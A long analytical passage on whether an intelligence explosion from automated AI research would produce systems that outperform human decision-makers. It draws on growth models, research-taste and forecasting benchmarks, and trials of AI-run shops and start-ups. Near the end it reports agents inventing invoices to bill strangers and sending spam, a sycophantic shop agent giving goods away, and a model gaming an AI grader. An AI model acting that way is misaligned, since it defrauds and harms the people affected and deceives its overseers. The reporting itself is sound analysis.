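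When r is 1.5, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that the equation predicts infinitely many doublings in less than four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Some limit would stop the growth first, but the equation could still describe a long stretch of growth before that. Ord also notes that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour. The machines become more numerous but not necessarily more intelligent, so the model may understate what happens if both their number and their intelligence increase.

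Premise 2 requires only that progress speeds up greatly, so an r below 1 would not by itself refute it. Chan and colleagues update Davidson's 2023 estimate of the automated workforce. They estimate that if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, OpenAI's hardware could already support the equivalent of about 20 million top researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

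If automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 in the case where r is 0.8, the growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 1,000^0.6, or about 63. It then declines, but software quality doubles about 40 times before the growth rate returns to its original level. This example includes no limit except diminishing returns, and a shortage of compute could remove most of the initial increase. Still, even a temporary boom could last long enough for AI to surpass human decision-makers.

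### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from historical data. For software quality to keep growing at a steady rate as ideas get harder to find, research labour has to grow at β/λ times that rate. So r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour. If software quality doubled three times while research labour doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this approach to three subfields of AI. Their central estimates of r, as reported by Chan and colleagues, were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only the last excludes a slowdown in progress. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had also concluded that the feedback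 could plausibly overcome diminishing returns.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how soon progress would become ten times as fast. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and about eight and a half doublings raise the growth rate tenfold. Software improvements alone currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, nine doublings take about 17 months. At that point, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

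The calculation uses a λ of 1.40, which is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas λ is at most 1 in the standard version of the model, as Ord presents it. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio, r. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about two years if λ is 1 and about three if λ is 0.6. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, so they leave out any immediate jump from adding millions of automated researchers.

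Weaknesses in the data could make the estimates of r too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, which may miss people in neighbouring fields whose work contributed. The estimates cover gains in training efficiency, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently a model runs. They also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so r could be higher. Economists have checked equations of this kind against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the growth in an intelligence explosion.

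Naam (2026), however, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that companies have needed exponentially more resources just to maintain the pace of progress. Writing in September, before METR published its findings, he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's findings weaken that observation but do not contradict his calculation, because Anthropic's resources were growing while its progress sped up. Chan and colleagues agree that AI's contribution had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

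Running more copies of an AI model also helps only up to a point, as Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026). He expects AI to become central to AI development but progress to look more linear than exponential. Copies of one model tend to propose similar solutions, so the ten-thousandth may add very little. One researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, but few could think of 300 tasks for agents every day.

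In the equation, this objection corresponds to a low λ that may fall further as the workforce grows. That would weaken the forecast considerably, since no past research workforce has grown a thousandfold in a few months. But Lambert's example depends on a person handing out the tasks. Under full automation, machines would hand them out too, and the remaining question would be whether they had enough different ideas worth testing.

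### Compute for experiments

A company that gained a million automated researchers but no new hardware would have very little compute for each of them to test ideas with.

How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress 3.5 times as fast, or ten times as fast if compute also grows tenfold. In this formula, extra labour always helps, but each addition helps less. But if each idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, additional researchers contribute nothing once the hardware is fully in use.

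A similar calculation can change whether we should expect an explosion. Suppose the λ of 0.6 in the favourable case above was estimated from a period when labour and compute grew together, and each accounted for half of the effect. With compute held fixed, λ falls to 0.3. With β still at 0.4, r drops from 1.5 to 0.75, and progress slows instead of accelerating.

Past data don't settle the question, because AI companies expanded their workforces and their computing power at the same time. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025, cited in Chan et al.) suggests, from limited data, that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments must grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in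 the largest models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones and could get better at it.

Some improvements also work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the example of a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of a network for each input. In its hypothetical numbers, the design makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. Past growth in compute therefore made such improvements look better than they would have on fixed hardware, which inflates estimates of r.

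Davidson thinks the bias is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time. In another invented example, a company's new algorithms seem to improve efficiency by about 3.3 times, but by only 2.5 times when the company tests them at the previous year's scale. Growth rates depend on the logarithm of these gains, so the correction lowers r by about a quarter. An r of 1.9 would still be well above 1, but an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, so even a modest correction could matter at the lower end of Ho and Whitfill's estimates.

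The most direct information from inside a company comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026) cites a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training, though the largest models may have used more.

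Kaplan's figures make it more plausible that AI could improve a lot without larger training runs. They do not show that research could continue at the same pace without more compute for experiments. Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Better algorithms could account for most of the progress even if researchers needed more and more hardware to find them.

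In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of its compute that a company can use to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. So even on their view, a shortage of research compute would slow the explosion but not prevent it.

A company could test this directly by giving similar research teams different amounts of labour and compute. Even without such an experiment, outside researchers could learn a good deal if companies disclosed more data. Chan and colleagues ask companies to report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Davidson wants them to publish how new algorithms perform at the previous year's scale.

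### Data

AI models have learned mostly from internet text and examples written by people. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are.

Much of the past progress in training efficiency came from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training methods and public text datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about one ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

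Some of the gain from better data came from collecting more of the internet, which companies cannot repeat indefinitely. Some came from selecting and cleaning text, which automated researchers could do more of without finding new text.

Models can also produce their own training data. In mathematics and coding, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the successful attempts. Chan and colleagues think this method suits AI research, because agents can quickly test whether a change helps. Fields such as biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive experiments. A shortage of data might therefore slow progress in AI research only a little, but leave AI much weaker in other fields.

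### Tasks that resist automation

If machines take over most of a job, the part left to people limits how fast the whole job can go. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of the research work a hundred times as fast as people, who still do the other 10 per cent at their old speed. The project then takes 0.1 + 0.9/100, or about 11 per cent, of the original time, so it goes about nine times as fast. However fast the AI becomes, the project can never go more than ten times as fast as it did originally.

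Lambert thinks the core of an AI researcher's job is hard to automate. AI can lower a single error measure, but the best researchers combine many ideas into a model that people find useful. He estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. He recalls that during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, researchers were excited about "AutoML", which they hoped would find better model designs automatically, but it never changed his own job. He expects today's systems to achieve more than AutoML did, but not to replace top researchers soon.

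Progress can still accelerate if machines keep taking over the tasks that humans still do. When the human share falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the maximum speed-up rises from ten times to a hundred times. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson and three co-authors in which sufficiently fast automation can cause explosive progress despite these bottlenecks. But that model covers hardware production as well as software, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will be automated last.

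This objection applies more to premise 1 than to premise 2. If research still requires people, it is not fully automated in the strict sense. Cotra's looser definition allows some human work, provided that the company would slow by less than a quarter without it.

### Long training runs

A new model must be trained before it can help build the next one. Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not necessarily shorten that time. The calculation that gives a tenfold speed-up in a year and a half does not include this delay. In that calculation, software quality is doubling about every two weeks by the ninth doubling, so several doublings would have to happen during a single training run.

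Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one pass through the loop takes. He shows that if this time stays fixed, capability cannot approach infinity at a finite date, however large the gains in each round. For that to happen, the generation time would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential, and he expects a period of such growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the loop.

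A fixed generation time limits the number of generations but not how much each improves on the last. If each generation took three months and were ten times as efficient as the one before, the fourth would be 10,000 times as efficient as the starting point after a year. Companies can also improve a model after its main training run, and more efficient methods could let them reach a given level of ability in less time. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these workarounds could help. Long training runs are therefore a good reason to doubt an explosion that takes days or weeks, but a weaker reason to doubt one that takes a year or two.

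### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over more of the research. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

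They disagreed about what would follow. Sixteen expressed some scepticism about explosive growth because of technical constraints. Eleven mentioned compute as a limiting factor and five mentioned data, though some of the eleven saw compute as an engineering problem that companies could solve. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. One company researcher expected gradual change that people could observe as it happened, rather than a sudden event.

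Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would overcome. Company researchers said they were confident because they had watched progress from the inside and seen earlier objections fail. Academics said their culture rewards criticism and that people in it remember decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. Some participants noted that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, and sceptics added that the companies have a financial interest in exaggerating what their systems can do.

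These numbers are weak evidence of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found some of the participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and recruited others through personal contacts. The interviews also took place before most of the automation that Anthropic reports. One professor they interviewed expected that once AI could carry out whole research projects, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means".

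## Does skill at AI research carry over to other decisions?

An intelligence explosion would first produce systems that are very good at AI research. Premise 3 fails if those systems would not also be better than humans at the decisions that matter to a shareholder or a general, such as which company to buy or when to attack.

### Why the skill might carry over

Running a research project is much like running anything else. A researcher decides which experiments deserve a limited supply of compute, abandons those going badly and acts before all the evidence is in. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this part of the job separately from programming. The AI under test only designed experiments and interpreted their results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run allowed 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. The eight problems came from areas such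 as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. At least two human experts, from a pool of 24, tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much compute to reach a comparable score. It also cost about one-thirtieth as much. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. So AI already allocates a scarce resource under uncertainty better than experts do, at least on these problems. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems for their quick feedback and easily verified results.

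Automated researchers could also work on skills that they don't need themselves. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that the leading companies are all trying to automate AI research and have little reason to automate other work first, except to raise or earn money. It expects other work to be automated soon afterwards. Before then, public models may spend a year or two performing far below their potential in other fields. If this is right, models may make poor business decisions today partly because companies have neglected that skill. A million automated researchers could fix this by building practice environments for negotiation or logistics, though they would still need a way to score the practice.

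General-purpose models have also improved in many fields at once. OpenAI reported in its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* that the model led in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to R&D World. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9 per cent with the help of software that preserved its reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels it completed.

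AI has improved just as fast at mathematics. In June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had kept unpublished (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). In November an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). On the same day, other mathematicians announced a proof of a more general version, made without AI.

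These results show that AI can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. They show less about how AI would run a company, because it is easier to tell whether a game was won or a proof is correct than whether a company was run well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability.

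### How models learn from checked answers

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding comes from training on verifiable feedback. A common version works like this:

1. The model makes several different attempts at the same problem.
2. A program checks each attempt, for instance by running the code, and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem.
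4. It adjusts the model to make the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

If three of eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.375, so each right attempt counts as +0.625 and each wrong one as −0.375. If all eight are wrong, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time, and a way to check the answers that takes little effort.

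Large business and military decisions rarely provide such quick and plentiful feedback. If an attempt at a coding problem takes ten minutes and a company runs a thousand at once, it can check 144,000 attempts a day. The result of a merger comes years later and depends heavily on luck. Suppose one executive makes the right decision 60 per cent of the time and another 55 per cent. Telling them apart reliably, by the usual statistical standards, would take about 1,500 decisions from each, which is more mergers than anyone carries out.

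A company also cannot try the same merger eight times and compare the results, so a merger that made money could still have been a mistake. People may also disagree about how good an outcome was, as when two governments reach opposite conclusions about whether the same war was worth fighting.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example of slow feedback in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Better technology let the cars drive in more places and collect more data, which improved the technology further, but this took over two decades because companies could not safely expand quickly. The program AlphaZero had a similar feedback loop but learned to play chess better than any person within hours, by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations leave much of what they know unwritten,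 so AI may have to learn separately in each industry and sometimes in each company.

Developers can get around slow feedback by training models on something they can measure sooner. For scientific judgment, one such measure is how often other researchers cite a paper. *TastyBench*, an early research update, found that leading models were "quite bad" at predicting how fast papers would gain citations. AI Research Brief's *700K Paper Pairs Distill Taste, Null Spaces Expose Blind Spots* (2026) describes a model that outperformed GPT-5.2 at judging research after training on citation data for 700,000 pairs of papers. So training can improve this kind of judgment where there is enough data.

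A model may learn to do well on the substitute rather than on the real goal. A paper can attract citations because its topic is fashionable, and a company can raise this quarter's profit by neglecting its factories. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even where the user wanted something else. He called the model very intelligent but very low in wisdom. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the feedback on the model had been negative.

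### Judging research before the results are in

Some decisions in AI research also lack quick feedback. A researcher who chooses between two proposals may wait months for the results of one and never see the results of the other. If skill at running experiments carries over to decisions with poor feedback, it should show up first in choices like this one.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could choose between proposals for AI safety research. They had an AI model write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. At first, the researchers' preferences matched one another's only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing the proposals in pairs. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, on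 which Baig and colleagues estimate human agreement at 77 per cent.

Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices 60 per cent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it spent more effort on reasoning. Giving models examples of earlier choices helped some but not others. Many models picked up crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably. Still, the gains newer models have made elsewhere do not show up in this test.

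The test measures agreement with people, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked, so a low score does not prove bad judgment. The researchers also spent only about six minutes on each proposal before the discussions. A model with better judgment than theirs would sometimes disagree with them, but a score near chance implies that its choices are unrelated to those of experienced researchers, which would be surprising. Baig and colleagues also found mistakes that better judgment cannot explain. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted some models' estimates of which was better by up to 25 percentage points.

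*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a much larger test with a similar result. AI agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas, including code generation and automated research, and the test measured how closely these matched the research people pursued in each area. The agents fell well short, and were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning them into concrete approaches. This standard is questionable because an original proposal would score badly, but experts who did not know which proposals came from AI also rated the AI proposals lower than 2026 papers by people, especially on their chance of success. The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst.

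Other results are more favourable to AI. Chan and colleagues note that in some situations, AI systems predict which research ideas will work more accurately than human experts do. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* cites Anthropic's tests on real research sessions, in which Opus 4.7 proposed a better next step than the human researcher in 50 per cent of cases, and Claude Mythos in 60 per cent. A next step is a smaller decision than a whole research programme, and its results usually arrive sooner.

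AI also does well at safety research when it can measure the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, all measurable with public tests. The agents' best methods reduced these behaviours significantly.

| Test | What the AI does | How the test scores it | Result |
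|---|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | Designs a series of experiments | Measured performance, within hours | Best model more than twice as efficient as experts |
| Chen and colleagues | Finds training methods that reduce bad behaviour | Public tests of that behaviour | Significant reductions |
| *TASTE* | Chooses between two proposals | Researchers' opinions | 60% for the best model, 77% for people |
| *IdeaTaste* | Writes research proposals | Similarity to research that people pursued | Well below human researchers |

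All four tests concern AI research, yet AI does much better in the two where it can try something and measure the result. This suggests that skill at research doesn't automatically become skill at deciding. A system that designs experiments better than experts but struggles to choose between two written proposals in the same field may do no better at choosing between two proposed mergers. The comparison is imperfect, because the tests used different models and the last two have no objective answer. It also covers only current systems, and an automated workforce could make improving AI's judgment of proposals one of its first projects.

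### One good answer and many good answers

If a model's choice between two proposals changes when their order is swapped, that inconsistency matters well beyond research. An organisation that hands over its decisions needs a system that gets them right every time, so the ability to make the right decision is not enough.

A high average score does not rule this problem out. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. If its mistakes are random, it will answer a given question correctly five times in a row only about 77 per cent of the time.

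Small error rates also add up in long tasks. If a plan has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole plan without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. A system that notices and corrects its own mistakes would do better.

Human reviewers could also help when a model answers inconsistently, because they would probably notice a wrong answer to a question that people find easy. But a company could catch some inconsistencies without a person by asking the model the same question several times in different words and investigating only when the answers differ.

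### Forecasting world events

Forecasting elections, wars and economic changes is closer to the work of executives and commanders. The outcomes take weeks or months to arrive and depend partly on luck, but the forecasts can eventually be checked, and many forecasters can answer the same question.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting programs, or bots, compete against ten professional forecasters. In a head-to-head score between the best bots and the professionals, zero means that they did equally well and a negative number means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' scores:

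| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were still slightly ahead in both 2026 seasons, but by too little to rule out chance. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95 per cent interval from −4.87 to +2.37 for the spring season, which allows for a modest advantage on either side and so does not prove that the two are equal. The best individual professionals remain ahead of the best bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

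AI did better in a public competition on the same site. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that on 20 August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, including first. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. He works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.

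ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. It had earlier extrapolated that AI would catch up in November. One system, from the company Cassi AI, also became the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

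The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. The superforecasters answered different questions from today's AI systems, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, raises two more objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The first is that many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where AI benefits from quick access to data rather than from good judgment. The second is that developers enter several systems every two weeks, so one of them will eventually do well by luck.

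On market questions, forecasters can also see the current market price, which already combines many people's opinions. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than this price, and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI could therefore get close to the superforecasters on these questions by copying the price, without understanding the events.

The Metaculus results are better evidence because people and bots forecast the same events at the same time. In these results, AI went from clearly worse than professional forecasters to roughly level with them in about a year. This weakens the claim that AI can become good only at tasks with instant feedback. But a forecasting question comes with clear wording, a deadline and an agreed way to settle the answer, which an executive doesn't have when working out which question to ask.

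### Is there a ceiling on prediction?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that people are already close to the limit of how well some events can be predicted, because the outcomes depend partly on chance.

The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, shows what such a limit would look like. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability q and a forecaster gives it a probability p, the expected score is:

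q·(1−q) + (p−q)²

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. Suppose a government has a 70 per cent chance of winning a vote. A forecaster who knows the true odds says 70 per cent and has an expected score of 0.21, while one who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.22. Learning the true odds would reduce the second forecaster's expected error by less than 5 per cent.

But q depends on what a forecaster can find out. Learning that three members of parliament plan to change sides, for example, changes the forecaster's odds and lowers the minimum error. An AI that could read every local newspaper might find facts of this kind that no human team would have time to look for. So the limit exists in principle, but nobody knows how far below the best human scores it is. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out, a score means little by itself, because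 anyone can be right every time about whether the sun will rise. Researchers can therefore only compare forecasters with one another.

The newest results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The bots improved by almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and then by only one point, too little to distinguish from chance. If people were near the limit, the bots' progress should slow at about this level, but it would also look like this for a season or two if AI were passing the human level on its way up. The prediction would be refuted if AI clearly beat current professionals over several seasons, and supported if the two stayed tied while AI improved quickly in other fields.

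An earlier comparison suggests that AI still had some room to improve. On market questions in spring 2026, superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 and the best AI about 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). The best AI's error would have to fall by about a third to match the superforecasters', but the comparison does not show how much lower anyone's error could get.

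### How large an edge would matter

A limit on how accurately anyone can predict would protect human decision-makers only if AI had to be much better than people to outcompete them. Where organisations make many similar decisions, a tiny advantage is enough. A trader who wins 51 per cent of even bets has about a 40 per cent chance of being ahead after ten bets and a 35 per cent chance of being behind. After 10,000 bets, the chance of being ahead rises to about 98 per cent. Banks, insurers and online shops make thousands of similar decisions, so a small improvement in forecasting could determine which of them survive.

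A company that makes one large acquisition in a decade is like the trader after a single bet. An advantage of one percentage point would almost never determine whether it outlasted its rivals, and nobody could detect the advantage from its record. Better forecasts also help only when they change what an organisation does. If a company enters a new market whenever it sees at least an even chance of success, forecasts of 60 and 70 per cent lead to the same decision.

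Machines could also replace people by being equally accurate and cheaper, but the saving matters less at the top of an organisation. If a chief executive costs $20 million a year and the company's revenue is $10 billion, replacing the executive with a free machine saves 0.2 per cent of revenue, and one bad strategic decision could cost far more. The board would therefore need to believe that the machine made such decisions at least as well as the executive.

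Even if prediction has a ceiling, AI could still outdo people in other ways, such as by coming up with better plans. Two generals might agree on the chance that an attack will work, but the one who thinks of a better attack would still win. Most of the AI proposals in *IdeaTaste* were weaker than people's plans, but in the mathematical results of 2026, AI found approaches that experts had missed. The difference again seems to depend on whether the AI can check its ideas before anyone has to act on them. AI can partly check a business plan or a battle plan in a simulation, but only if the simulation is close enough to the real market or enemy.

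## How well do machines run businesses?

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a start-up, supplied the equipment and labour. AI research gives little practice in this kind of work, where an agent deals with customers and suppliers for weeks and the result is measured in money.

### Project Vend

The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius chose the products, looked for suppliers, set the prices and talked to customers over a workplace chat program. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for a fee. The business started with about $1,000 and was worth less than $800 a month later.

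Claudius lost money mainly by being too eager to please customers, a tendency in AI models that researchers call sycophancy. Customers talked it into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes, a novelty one customer had requested, for less than it had paid. It also failed to act when someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, promising only to keep the request in mind.

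By August 2025, AI companies and related firms had seven such machines in their offices, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents made all the business decisions, while people still did the physical work.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer versions of Claude, kept better records of stock and customers, and reported to another agent, a "chief executive" named Seymour Cash. It opened branches in New York and London, and rarely had a loss-making week. The AI chief executive apparently contributed little to this. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic gave more credit to fixed procedures, such as making the shop's agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Both agents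 ran on similar models, so it's not surprising that both gave in easily.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reported in June that the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. A café gives an agent more to manage than a vending machine does, but opening one is little evidence that the agent can run it profitably. Any measure of profit would have to include the fees for human help and the cost of running the model, and a fair comparison would need a similar café with a human manager. Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in how these projects look, because it has its own platform for AI-run companies.

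### Start-ups with real bank accounts

The newest models have done worse with companies of their own. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each invented and ran five real businesses, and all 15 lost money. Under the rules described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and nobody was allowed to help. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales. They had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

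| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing for three days would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is weak evidence of which would manage a business best. Most people who start a company also lose money in the first 77 hours. No human founders were tested under the same rules, so the results show only that the models cannot make money quickly from a new business.

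Another company, Bottleneck Labs, imposed fewer rules. In its *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over a live phone app for 24 hours with $350 and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It made some sensible changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and no new revenue, and the agent had $250.50 left.

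Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a repeat of an earlier experiment, with seven models each given $300, a computer and 72 hours. None earned anything. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Muse chose to sleep for more than 40 hours.

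The test for obsolescence has to count fraud as a loss even when it is profitable. If the invoices had brought in money, a score based on the bank balance would have ranked Qwen first. A human manager who did the same could go to prison, and the owner might have to repay the victims.

### Running a simulated software company

Tests in real businesses are slow and hard to repeat, so researchers also use simulations. *CEO-Bench* (2026), by Chen, Narasimhan and Liu at Princeton University, puts an agent in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. If its balance drops below zero, it goes bankrupt and the run ends. Otherwise, the score is the cash left on the last day.

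The agent has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development, rents computing capacity and negotiates with large customers. It cannot see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from cancellations, complaints and sales. Customers fall into 26 groups with different tastes, some of which the company has to discover through market research.

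A customer in the simulation accepts a subscription if two conditions hold:

- The price C is within the customer's budget.
- The quality the customer perceives, Q, is at least the quality the customer expects at that price, R(C).

R rises with the price, so an expensive product has to be better. Customers reconsider when their monthly bill is due. Meanwhile their satisfaction, S, moves gradually towards the current gap between perceived and expected quality:

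S today = λ·(S yesterday) + (1−λ)·(Q − R(C))

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly customers change their minds. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the gap has been +1 for a long time. The company then raises its price, and the gap falls to −1. After t days, satisfaction is −1 + 2 × 0.9^t, which first turns negative on day seven. Satisfaction affects the company's reputation, which affects how many new customers arrive. A bad price increase can look like a success for a week or more because revenue rises before the damage appears.

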